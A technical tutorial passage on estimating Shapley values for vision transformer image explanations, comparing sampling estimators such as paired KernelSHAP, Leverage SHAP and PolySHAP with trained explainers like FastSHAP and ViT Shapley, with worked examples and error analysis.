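This is the average of the effect of adding S to the empty image and the effect of removing S from the full one. For a single patch, it is the halfway point that matched the exact Shapley values in the three-patch game.

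The averaging works because it makes pairwise interactions additive. Suppose the value function contains a term that applies only when patches i and j are both visible, written $z_iz_j$. Its difference between a coalition and the complement is

$$z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=z_i+z_j-1$$

which has no product left in it. If patches interact only in pairs, paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact once it has enough coalitions to determine a solution. With 196 patches, 195 suitable pairs are enough.

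Permutation sampling can also use pairing, by running each order forwards and then backwards. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give exact values when patches interact only in pairs. This is why the example above gave exact values, since C, B, A is the reverse of A, B, C.

For value functions with more complicated interactions, they prove that n pairs never give a larger variance than n single coalitions, once n is large. But n pairs take twice as many evaluations, so this doesn't prove that pairing is better for the same number of evaluations. Covert and Lee did make that comparison, but their proof covers only the unbiased version and requires a condition on the value function.

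The experimental evidence for pairing is more convincing. In 2020, Covert and Lee found that ordinary KernelSHAP needed about nine times as many samples as the paired version, on average across four datasets of tables and gene measurements. Musco and Witter later found that pairing cut the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

Mayer and Wüthrich also compared the paired forms of KernelSHAP and permutation sampling on an artificial game with ten players. Permutation sampling was more accurate for the same number of samples, but each of its samples, an order and its reverse, takes about 20 evaluations, while KernelSHAP's pair of coalitions takes two. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of evaluations.

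Permutation sampling has one advantage over KernelSHAP when the value function is the sum of two terms, one depending only on the left half of the image and the other only on the right half. A single order then gives each half its correct total, while KernelSHAP only approaches those totals as the sample grows. A vision transformer is unlikely to separate this way, because its attention layers mix information from all visible patches.

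### How many evaluations are enough?

The variance of an estimate is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of evaluations, so its typical error is proportional to 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. Covert and Lee proved this rate for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP and observed it for the standard version. Mayer and Wüthrich proved it for the standard version and derived a formula for the size of the error. In a game with four players, the formula closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated runs, even with 256 samples per run.

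This regularity makes it possible to decide during a run when to stop. Covert and Lee's rule compares the largest standard deviation of any estimate with the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, and stops when the ratio falls below a threshold t, such as 0.01:

$$\max_i \hat\sigma_i< t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\beta_i-\min_i\hat\beta_i\bigr)$$

To estimate how much the regression's answer would vary from run to run, the program also solves the regression separately on batches of m samples and computes the variance of those answers. Multiplying this variance by m/n gives the approximate variance of the answer from all n samples.

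The same reasoning gives a forecast of how many samples are needed. If the largest standard deviation is 4% of the gap after 10,000 samples, reducing it to 1% takes 16 times as many, or 160,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts tended to be too high but became more accurate as samples accumulated.

Parts of the ranking can be unreliable even when the estimates meet the threshold. If the estimates range from −0.01 to 0.04, the rule with t = 0.01 stops sampling at a standard deviation of 0.0005. This is precise enough to identify the most important patches. But many of the 196 values may be less than 0.0005 apart, so their order could change in another run.

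Covert and colleagues found in 2022 that a vision transformer required 100,000 or more evaluations per image, which would take at least 2.8 hours at a tenth of a second each. Several estimators published since then are claimed to reach the same accuracy with fewer evaluations, but their developers report no tests with 196 players.

### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP's sampling distribution is a reasonable guess, but it isn't the best choice for a regression. Musco and Witter replaced it with one based on leverage scores, which measure how strongly each data point can influence a least-squares fit. Computing these scores for 2^196 coalitions would normally be impossible, but they proved that the score of a coalition is simply

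$$\ell_S=\binom{d}{|S|}^{-1}$$

All coalition sizes have the same total score, so Leverage SHAP draws each size from 1 to 195 with equal probability and then picks that many patches at random. Compared with KernelSHAP, it draws coalitions of 98 patches about three times as often and coalitions of one patch about a seventeenth as often.

The regression has to correct for the new distribution to keep the same target, so it multiplies each squared error by a weight proportional to 1/(|S|(d − |S|)). A single-patch coalition therefore gets about 49 times the weight of one with 98 patches. Leverage SHAP also uses paired sampling and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

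The method comes with a guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, it needs on the order of

$$d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

evaluations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of its additive model is then at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of patches. For 196 patches and ε = δ = 0.1, the expression comes to about 21,000, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is not a usable budget.

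The guarantee concerns the fit of the additive model, whereas users care about the Shapley values. Musco and Witter show that it implies

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

where γ is the additive model's smallest possible weighted squared error divided by the variance of the Shapley values across patches. In the three-patch game γ is 0.23. It becomes large when patches interact strongly or when their Shapley values are nearly equal, and the bound is then weak. In the experiments, the actual errors also grew with γ. The bound also covers only the total over all patches, so a single patch could have most of the error.

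Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight tabular datasets with up to about 100 features, but not on image games. They used decision-tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP library's optimized KernelSHAP. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, KernelSHAP would need about twice as many to match it.

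On the dataset about crime in local communities, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimized version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The optimized version already used pairing and avoided repeated coalitions, so most of the improvement came from those two changes. Musco and Witter note that later work proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP comparable to the one for Leverage SHAP.

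### Regression-adjusted estimators

An additive model is easy to fit but can't represent interactions. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow a more flexible model f, as long as its exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Decision trees meet this condition. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

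The method fits f to the sampled coalitions, calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second by sampling.

For the second term, it uses the maximum sample reuse estimator, which writes the Shapley value of patch i as a weighted average over coalitions that contain the patch minus a weighted average over coalitions that don't. Every evaluation then contributes to the estimate for every patch. The estimator is very noisy when applied to v alone, because its variance depends on the squared size of v, which is usually much larger than the changes that individual patches cause. When it is applied to v − f, its variance depends on the squared errors of f, which are small if f fits well.

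Using the same coalitions to fit f and to correct it would bias the estimates, because f fits its training data too closely. The method therefore divides the sample into ten parts, fits f on nine of them and calculates the correction on the tenth. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the results. The final estimates are unbiased, which also helps when they serve as training labels for an explainer, because random errors tend to average out over many labels.

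If f is additive and the method skips this division, it gives the same result as Leverage SHAP on the same coalitions, so the improvement comes from the trees. With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree-based version's mean squared error over eight tabular datasets was 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. Its typical error was therefore about 2.5 times smaller than KernelSHAP's.

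These tests partly favored the method, because the explained model for datasets with 30 or more features was a random forest, which is made of decision trees and so suits a tree-based f. For smaller datasets, the explained model was a neural network, and the tree-based version still did well. On bike-sharing data, for example, its squared error was 4.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's.

With few samples, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP is more accurate. Witter and colleagues did not test any image games. At 40 evaluations per player, an image with 196 patches would take 7,840 evaluations. It is an open question whether trees could learn a vision transformer's value function from that many.

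### PolySHAP and interaction terms

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, take a different approach to interactions. They keep KernelSHAP's regression but add terms for groups of patches, each of which applies only when the whole group is visible. After fitting the coefficients, the method divides each group's coefficient equally among its members:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

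where T runs over the groups in the model. A pairwise term describes the three-patch game exactly. The head contributes 0.5, the body 0.4, and the pair −0.2 for their overlap. Dividing the −0.2 equally gives the head 0.4 and the body 0.3.

With ordinary sampling, adding terms for pairs of patches to the regression made the estimates more accurate, and adding terms for groups of three improved them further. But with paired sampling, KernelSHAP and the version with terms for all pairs of patches gave the same Shapley estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this holds for every value function, provided the sample is large enough to fit both models. This is probably because, by the algebra above, the difference in any product of two patches is already additive within a pair of complementary coalitions, so a pairwise term cannot change the Shapley estimates.

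This theorem explains much of the success of paired sampling. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches, and a regression with a term for each pair would need at least that many evaluations. Paired KernelSHAP accounts for every pair without adding these terms, and it can give an estimate from a few hundred evaluations.

PolySHAP can therefore improve on paired KernelSHAP only by including groups of three or more patches. A set of 196 patches contains about 1.2 million groups of three, so a full third-order regression would need far more evaluations than the 100,000 it is meant to reduce. PolySHAP can include just some of these groups, but the gains are smaller.

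The tests covered 15 games, four of them with images. Two of the image games used a vision transformer and had 9 and 16 players, where each player was a square block of patches. The other two had 14 and 16 players. Third-order PolySHAP did best on several of the small tabular games. In games with 60 to 101 players, none of which involved images, the budget allowed only a few groups of three players, and the improvements were modest.

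The only other method with comparable accuracy was the regression-adjusted method with trees, although it did poorly on one of the artificial games with 60 players. The comparison included the image games, which tested this method on vision transformers, but only with 9 and 16 players.

Groups of three also can't fully capture the interactions among five or more players that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* found in vision transformers. Of the improvements to KernelSHAP, pairing has the best case for use with 196 patches, because it adds no terms to the regression and has a proof that applies to any value function.

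### Fewer and larger players

Another way to reduce the computation is to divide the image into fewer pieces. The square blocks in the games above can cut through objects, so two recent methods use regions that follow the content of the image.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of regions for each image. The method starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighboring regions, preferring pairs that are small, compact and similar in color, until one region covers the whole image. It then works back down the tree, splitting the region with the largest value into its two parts at each step until it has used its budget of evaluations. Most of the budget therefore goes to the regions that matter for the prediction, and unimportant background can remain in large pieces. The experiments used budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations.

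The method estimates Owen values, although Rashid and colleagues call them Shapley values. An Owen value averages only over orders in which the parts of each region appear consecutively.

This can change the results considerably. Suppose any one of three patches, A, B and C, is enough to raise the probability of "dog" from 0.1 to 0.8. The first patch to appear gets the full 0.7 and the others get nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.7/3, or about 0.23. If the tree puts B and C in one region and A in another, B and C must appear next to each other, which leaves four orders (ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA). A comes first in half of them and gets 0.35, while B and C get 0.175 each. The three patches have identical effects on the classifier, but A gets twice as much credit as B or C because of how the tree groups them.

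Ordinary Shapley values for the regions have the same problem. If B and C form a single player, the game has two players with identical effects, and each gets 0.35. The Shapley values of B and C as separate patches add up to 0.47, so merging them lowers their combined credit even though the classifier and the image are the same.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) argues that the choice of players should be a central design decision, since changing the players changes the explanation. Its players are shapes, which are connected areas darker or brighter than a given level, with any holes filled in. The method labels each shape by size and geometry, such as "elongated" or "circle", and uses KernelSHAP to estimate their Shapley values. A user can then learn that a large elongated shape supported the prediction, which a grid of patch values doesn't directly show. Prabhakaran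 and colleagues tested the method on three networks, including a Base-size vision transformer.

Unlike patches, these shapes can lie inside one another and need not cover the whole image. A pixel remains visible as long as at least one shape containing it is in the coalition, so removing a small shape has no effect while a larger shape around it is present. Areas outside all the shapes always remain visible, so even the empty coalition shows part of the image. The method fills hidden areas with gray, which can cause missingness bias. It normally explains the logit instead of the probability.

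To draw a heatmap, the method gives each pixel the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it. A small shape inside several larger ones can look important because its pixels also receive the larger shapes' values.

Region values can be better when the user wants to know which objects or parts of objects influenced a prediction. They can't serve as reference values for testing patch-level estimates, because even an exact region value doesn't show how much each patch inside the region contributes.

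## Training a network to predict the values without knowing them

Sampling methods estimate Shapley values from scratch for each new image, even if they have already processed many similar ones. A trained explainer can use what it learned from earlier images that resemble the new one.

Labeling a training set with Shapley values for a network to imitate would take too much computation. ImageNette has 9,469 training images, so at 100,000 evaluations per image, labeling them all would take about 950 million evaluations, or three years at a tenth of a second each. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the labels by using KernelSHAP's regression as the network's training loss.

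### From regression to training loss

KernelSHAP searches for the 196 numbers that best fit the coalition values of one image. FastSHAP searches for one set of network weights θ whose outputs give the best fit on average over all images:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y}\,\mathbb E_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{xy}(S)-v_{xy}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here x is a training image, y a class and S a coalition drawn from KernelSHAP's distribution. The value $v_{xy}(S)$ is normally the surrogate's probability for class y when only the patches in S are visible, and $\hat\phi_i$ is the explainer's estimate for patch i. The estimates must also satisfy efficiency.

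The loss uses only the explainer's outputs and coalition values, each of which takes one model evaluation, so training doesn't require known Shapley values. For a single image, minimizing this loss is the KernelSHAP problem, whose exact solution is the image's Shapley values. A flexible enough network can minimize the loss for every image at once, so the average loss is lowest when the outputs are each image's Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues prove this under ideal conditions, with enough data, perfect optimization and a network able to represent the function from images to Shapley values.

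A network can learn an average without being told it. If it trains on rolls of a die with a squared-error loss, it learns to predict 3.5, although no roll is ever 3.5. Similarly, one coalition value isn't enough to determine any patch's Shapley value, but the estimates with the smallest average squared error across coalitions are the Shapley values.

The reason is that the loss for one image splits into two parts. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* proves a general version of this for any set of coalitions. With KernelSHAP's full distribution, and for estimates that satisfy efficiency, it becomes

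$$\mathcal L(\hat\phi)=\mathcal L(\phi)+\frac{1}{2H_{d-1}}\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2,\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$$

The training loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the loss that the exact Shapley values would give, which training can't change. The second is the squared error of the estimates multiplied by a constant. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the error, even though nobody knows either part separately.

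We can check this in the small three-patch game, where A is the dog's head, B is its body and C is the lawn. With d = 3, the constant is 1/3.

| Estimates for A, B, C | Squared error | Loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.0067 | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.02 | 0.0133 | 0.0067 |
| 0.233 each | 0.0867 | 0.0356 | 0.0289 |

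In every row, the last column is a third of the squared error. Even the exact values have a loss above zero, because of the overlap between head and body.

Computing the loss requires only a way to evaluate coalitions, so researchers have used it for other kinds of games. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to an agent's choice of actions. In *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), the players are training examples, and the value of a coalition comes from a model trained on only the examples in that coalition. Each evaluation requires training a model, so the paper also proposes ways to approximate the coalition values.

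### One training step

ViT Shapley, which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the FastSHAP loss with a vision transformer as the explainer. The surrogate has already finished training and no longer changes. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. For each image, draw coalitions from KernelSHAP's distribution and pair each one with its complement.
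3. Run the surrogate on these coalitions, the full image and the empty image, and record the probabilities of all classes.
4. Run the explainer once on the complete image to get an estimate for every patch and class.
5. Shift the estimates for each class so that they satisfy efficiency.
6. For each coalition, add up the estimates of its visible patches, subtract the sum from the surrogate's gain over the empty image, and square the difference.
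7. Average the squares and adjust the explainer's weights slightly to reduce the average.

Suppose the explainer's raw estimates for the head, body and lawn are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They sum to 1.0 instead of 0.7, so the shift subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The sampled pair is the body alone and the head with the lawn. The body alone raises the probability of "dog" by 0.4, but its estimate is only 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The head and lawn together raise it by 0.5, which equals the sum of their estimates, so the error is zero.

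If training could change the estimates directly, this step would raise the body's estimate and, because the total can't change, lower the head's and lawn's by half as much each. The estimates for the body and lawn would move toward their true values of 0.3 and 0, but the head's would move away from its true value of 0.4, and steps with other coalitions would have to correct this.

Pairing each coalition with its complement removes some of this noise. Even when the estimates are exact, a step using only the head would wrongly raise its estimate, because the head alone raises the probability by 0.5, which is 0.1 more than its Shapley value. The complement, body and lawn, also raises the probability by 0.1 more than the sum of its estimates. Together, the two coalitions push all three estimates up equally, and the efficiency shift cancels this increase completely. The cancellation is exact whenever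 patches interact only in pairs, the same property that makes paired KernelSHAP accurate.

Jethani and colleagues found that pairing made the explainer more accurate on all four of their tabular datasets, for any given number of coalitions per input above one. Using more coalitions generally helped too.

They state that the gradient's variance is inversely proportional to the number of images times the number of coalitions per image. This overstates the benefit of extra coalitions, because coalitions from the same image share whatever is unusual about that image, and only a larger batch of images averages that out.

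### The efficiency correction

The shift in step 5 divides any gap in the total equally among the patches:

$$\hat\phi_i\leftarrow\hat\phi_i+\frac1d\Bigl(v(D)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_j\hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

This shift is called additive efficient normalization. The estimates for 196 patches can be treated as a point in 196-dimensional space, where the points with the correct total form a flat surface. The shift moves the estimates to the nearest point on that surface. The true Shapley values also lie on it, so by Pythagoras's theorem the shift never moves the estimates farther from them.

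In the example above, the shift lowered the total squared error from 0.05 to 0.02. The guarantee covers only this total, so an individual estimate can still get worse. The estimate for the body was correct at 0.3 before the shift and 0.1 too low afterward.

Jethani and colleagues compared using the correction during training, only when producing explanations, and not at all. The figures below are average distances from reference values on two tabular datasets, so lower is better.

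| Use of the correction | Census data | Bankruptcy data |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Only after training | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| During and after training | 0.023 | 0.030 |

They also tried adding a penalty for wrong totals to the loss. The penalty increased the average distance in all six comparisons, with and without the correction.

In theory, it shouldn't matter whether the correction comes during training or afterward. Without it, the loss in the three-patch game is lowest at 0.44, 0.34 and 0.04, each 0.04 above the patch's Shapley value. In larger games too, the difference is the same for every patch, so a single correction at the end would remove it.

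In practice, the uncorrected loss makes training harder, probably because it puts too much weight on the total. With 196 patches, an error that is the same for every patch adds about 950 times as much to the loss as an error of equal overall size that leaves the total unchanged. Much of the training signal therefore concerns the total, which the correction can set without any learning.

FastSHAP's own image explainer didn't use the correction. It was a modified ResNet-50 that gave one estimate per cell of a 14 × 14 grid, and Jethani and colleagues found that its explanations were still good. Their image tests used only the ranking of the cells, which doesn't change when every estimate is too high by the same amount. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) also leaves out the correction, but it trains on estimated Shapley values instead of coalition values.

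The correction adds only one run of the surrogate to each explanation, to get its probabilities for the full image. The empty image requires no extra run because attention masking gives it the same value every time. A user who needs only the ranking of patches for one class can skip the correction.

### A bound on the estimation error

Covert and colleagues prove that the loss limits how far the estimates can be from the true values. For an explainer that satisfies efficiency,

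$$\mathbb E\,\bigl\|\hat\phi-\phi\bigr\|_2\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\bigl(\mathcal L(\theta)-\mathcal L^*\bigr)}$$

The left side is the average error over images and classes. The error for one image and class is the square root of the sum of the squared patch errors. $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values, so the difference in parentheses is the explainer's excess loss.

The proof relies on strong convexity, which means that a function curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount, like a bowl with no flat parts. A point only slightly higher than the bottom of such a bowl must also be close to it horizontally. For one image, the loss is strongly convex in the 196 estimates, and the Shapley values minimize it among estimates with the correct total.

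To find the curvature, consider again moving a little credit from patch j to patch i, which affects only the coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. Under KernelSHAP's distribution, the probability that a coalition contains i but not j is

$$P(i\in S,\;j\notin S)=\frac{1}{2H_{d-1}}$$

For 196 patches this is 8.5%, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided whether each patch was visible. It is low because many of KernelSHAP's coalitions are nearly empty or nearly full. The formula implies that the loss is strongly convex with constant $1/H_{d-1}$ for any image and classifier.

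For each image, the squared error is then at most $2H_{d-1}$ times the excess loss. Averaging over images gives the same bound on the mean squared error. The average error can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error, which gives the theorem. The two-part split of the loss shows that the bound on the squared error is an equality, so the theorem loses precision only in going from the mean squared error to the average error.

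The harmonic number $H_{d-1}$ grows slowly, from 3.32 for 16 patches to 5.85 for 196. With 196 patches, an excess loss of 0.01 allows an average error of up to

$$\sqrt{2\times5.85\times0.01}\approx0.34$$

Spread evenly over the patches, this is an error of 0.024 per patch, about five times the largest possible average Shapley value. An excess loss of 0.01 is therefore far too high. Getting the typical error down to 0.0005 per patch would require an excess loss of about 0.000004.

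The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach a low loss. The loss is convex in the estimates but not in the network's weights, so training can stall well above the minimum.

### Why the bound can't certify an explainer

Using the theorem on a real explainer requires $\mathcal L^*$, the loss that the exact Shapley values would have. It depends on how strongly the patches interact and is unknown for 196 patches. Without it, we can't tell from an explainer's loss how accurate the explainer is. For example, an explainer with a loss of 0.02 is perfect if $\mathcal L^*$ is also 0.02, but its average error could be as high as 0.48 if $\mathcal L^*$ is zero.

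Estimating $\mathcal L^*$ would require accurate Shapley values for a sample of images, which could be used to measure the explainer's error directly. The explainer's own loss is also estimated from a limited number of images and coalitions, which adds uncertainty. Covert and colleagues themselves consider the bound unappealing as an evaluation metric.

The loss is more useful for comparing explainers. If two explainers use the same surrogate and images, $\mathcal L^*$ is the same for both and cancels when their losses are subtracted. The difference between their losses, multiplied by $2H_{d-1}$, is the difference between their mean squared errors. Covert and colleagues therefore chose the architecture and training settings using the loss on a fixed set of validation images and coalitions.

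The explainer's loss is easier to interpret when compared with that of a baseline that gives every patch an equal share of the total. Measuring the baseline's loss takes only surrogate evaluations. If the baseline has a loss of 0.030 and the explainer has 0.025, the explainer's mean squared error is lower by 11.7 × 0.005, or about 0.06. The comparison doesn't show how much error remains.

Losses aren't comparable between explainers trained on different surrogates. A surrogate that hardly reacts to missing patches gives nearly the same probability for every coalition, which is easy to fit. Its explainer could have a very low loss and still give little information about the original classifier.

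### The training recipe

Covert and colleagues used a Base-size vision transformer for the explainer and initialized it with the surrogate's weights, which worked better than the other initializations they tried. The surrogate can already recognize the relevant objects, so the explainer only has to learn how to divide the credit.

The explainer has one extra self-attention block and three fully connected layers in place of the classification head. The width of those layers is four times the length of a token. Each patch's token yields one estimate per class, so a single pass produces 1,960 estimates for ImageNette's ten classes. The explainer keeps the class token because the pretrained network takes it as input, but discards the token's output.

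| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Images per batch | 64 |
| Coalitions per image | 32 |
| Passes through the training set (epochs) | 100 |
| Optimizer | AdamW |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0001, with a cosine schedule |
| Changes to training images | random crops, flips and color changes |
| Final model | the one with the lowest validation loss |

They also applied a tanh function to the explainer's outputs, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and found that this stabilized training. Shapley values for a probability always lie in this range, so the limit doesn't exclude any correct value.

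Training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for the larger MURA dataset, on two GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. One card held the surrogate and the other held the explainer because memory was limited. These times don't include training the surrogate, which took another 50 epochs.

Most of the forward passes in this stage are through the surrogate. Each batch needs 64 passes through the explainer and 64 × 32 = 2,048 through the surrogate, one per coalition. Over 100 epochs, this comes to 3,200 coalitions per training image, or about 30 million for ImageNette, roughly a thirtieth of the 950 million needed to label the images with KernelSHAP. For MURA, with 33,071 training images, the total is about 106 million.

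Because the random crops change the image in every epoch, the explainer gets only 32 coalition values for each version of an image. KernelSHAP couldn't determine 196 Shapley values from so few. The explainer can learn from them by combining evidence from thousands of images, because similar images have similar explanations.

When evaluations take more compute, it may be better to reuse them. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* evaluates 512 coalitions once for each training example (a question with an image) and uses the results in all 250 epochs. Drawing 512 new coalitions in every epoch would take 128,000 evaluations per example. But reused coalitions have the same sampling noise in every epoch, so the explainer can start to memorize it. Reuse also doesn't combine well with random crops, since each new crop needs its own evaluations.

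*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) criticizes the overhead of ViT Shapley, which requires separate training stages for the surrogate and the explainer. The user must then store and run a separate explainer alongside the classifier, which doubles the storage.

### The architecture comparison

In 2022 Covert and colleagues compared six versions of the explainer on ImageNette. In the first four, the backbone consists of layers taken from a pretrained network, and "frozen" means that training left those layers unchanged. The U-Net is a convolutional network that outputs a map of the image.

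| Explainer | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| No extra attention block, frozen backbone | 4.332 | 4.351 |
| No extra attention block, trained backbone | 4.331 | 4.351 |
| Extra attention block, frozen backbone | 4.319 | 4.339 |
| Extra attention block, trained backbone | 4.309 | 4.318 |
| Vision transformer trained from scratch | 4.331 | 4.341 |
| U-Net | 4.332 | 4.338 |

The version with the extra attention block and a trained backbone did best on both sets of images, so it was the right choice among the six. The order of the others is less certain. The test losses of the U-Net, the transformer trained from scratch and the frozen version with the extra block differ by only 0.003, and the comparison doesn't show how much each loss varies over repeated runs.

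Without the extra attention block, training the backbone did not improve results on the test images, even though a trained backbone can represent everything a frozen one can. This suggests that the training process, not the network's capacity, limited performance.

The test losses range from 4.318 to 4.351, a difference of less than 1%. The architecture could still matter a lot, because most of each loss may be a part that no explainer can remove. If the exact Shapley values had a test loss of 4.317, the best version would be 0.001 above the minimum and the worst 0.034, so the worst would have 34 times the mean squared error. If the exact values had a loss of 3, the worst version's mean squared error would be only 2.5% higher than the best's.

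The figures can't go into the theorem directly either. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so under the formula even equal shares can't have a loss above 1, and losses above 4 must include an additional scale factor. A loss for equal shares on the same scale would have shown whether a difference of 0.033 is large compared with what the explainers had learned in total.

### How training fails

A falling loss doesn't guarantee useful explanations, and several problems are easy to miss in a single average. The most common checks compare losses on the same validation images and coalitions.

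| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The explainer has learned almost nothing | Its loss is close to the loss of equal shares |
| It gives nearly the same map for every image | Exchanging maps between images hardly raises the loss |
| It has memorized the training images | Training loss falls while validation loss rises |
| The gradients are too noisy | The loss fluctuates without falling, and larger batches or more coalitions help |
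| The surrogate hardly reacts to missing patches | The loss is very low, but so is the loss of equal shares |
| It does badly on some classes | The average looks normal, but the loss for those classes is close to that of equal shares |

Photographs usually have their main object near the center, so an explainer that always credits the central patches can do better than equal shares without using the content of the image. To check for this, one can give each image the map of another image, apply the efficiency correction again and recompute the loss. The two images should be from the same class, since otherwise a map that depends only on the class would pass the test.

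Memorization is a greater risk with small datasets, but FastSHAP did fairly well with few images. Jethani and colleagues trained it on subsets of ImageNette, stopping when the validation loss hadn't improved for 20 epochs. They scored the explanations by how the classifier's accuracy changed as they hid or revealed the most important regions. FastSHAP did better than most of the other methods with a quarter of the training images, and it remained competitive with a tenth, or about 950 images.

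Because the loss averages over all classes, an explainer can have a low loss and still estimate the Shapley values for less likely classes poorly. For a photograph of a parachute, the probabilities of the other nine ImageNette classes usually stay low for most coalitions, so their Shapley values are small and errors in them add little to the loss.

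## Accuracy and computing cost of a trained explainer against sampling

An explainer's loss doesn't show how far its estimates are from the true Shapley values, so researchers can compare the estimates with the results of running a sampling method for a very long time on a few images. When Covert and colleagues did this for ViT Shapley in 2022, one pass through their explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with paired sampling after 40,000 model evaluations.

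### The comparison with KernelSHAP

To get reference values, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNette images until it met the stopping rule described earlier, with a fairly loose threshold of 0.1. Even with paired sampling, each image took between 30 minutes and two hours and required roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations.

They then measured how close the explainer and shorter KernelSHAP runs came to the reference values. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared patch errors. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the estimates lie on a rising straight line against the reference values, and the Spearman correlation is the same calculation with ranks in place of values. In the three-patch game, the measures give these results:

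| Estimates for A, B, C | L2 distance | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0 (exact) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.317, 0.267, 0.117 | 0.147 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.141 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

In the second row, every value has moved halfway toward the average of 0.233. Both correlations are still perfect, although the lawn, which contributes nothing, now gets 0.117. A network trained with a squared-error loss tends to make this kind of mistake when the image doesn't clearly determine the values, because predictions near the average keep the expected error low. Of the three measures, only the L2 distance detects the mistake.

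Ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations per image to match the explainer, and the paired version needed about 40,000 on average. The explainer's correlation with the reference values was nearly 0.8 for the target class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other nine classes.

A correlation of 0.8 leaves a lot of error. If it is a Pearson correlation, the best linear fit to the explainer's estimates accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variance in the reference values across patches, and at 0.7 it accounts for 49%. Such an explanation can show which part of the image mattered, but its ordering of two patches with similar values is unreliable. The converged KernelSHAP estimates also got better insertion and deletion scores than the explainer's estimates did.

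### Limits of the comparison

The reference values are estimates, and the stopping rule alone allows large errors in them. If the estimates for an image range from −0.01 to 0.04, the rule allows a standard deviation of up to 0.005, which is as large as the highest possible average Shapley value.

The number of evaluations gives a better idea of the actual error, because squared error is inversely proportional to it. A reference from 300,000 paired evaluations has a squared error about 7.5 times smaller than an estimate from 40,000, and a reference from 1.2 million has one 30 times smaller. The 40,000-evaluation estimate was about as far from the reference as the explainer was. Errors in the reference therefore made up about 3% to 12% of the explainer's squared distance from it, and the rest was the explainer's own error.

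This calculation assumes that the shorter KernelSHAP runs were separate from the reference runs. If they were the first part of the reference runs, they shared some of the reference's errors, and the comparison slightly favored KernelSHAP.

Noise in the reference distorts rankings more, because it can put patches with nearly equal values in the wrong order. Even a perfect explainer would then have a Spearman correlation with the reference below 1.

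Other researchers have used much shorter runs as their reference. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) treats KernelSHAP estimates from 500 evaluations per image as the ground truth. Its vision transformer divides an image of the usual size into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so the reference has about ten evaluations per patch, compared with about 1,500 in the shortest reference runs of the 2022 comparison. One of the measures in the 2025 paper is the overlap between the ten highest-ranked patches in the reference and in the tested method. Noise in the reference can lower a method's score on this measure even when the method ranks patches correctly.

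The sample of 100 images is also small, with about ten per class. If the explainer failed badly on one image in a hundred, a random sample of this size would have a 37% chance of containing no such failure. A small sample was hard to avoid, because computing the reference values took 50 to 200 hours. All the images came from ImageNette, whose objects are large, and Covert and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the X-rays or the pets.

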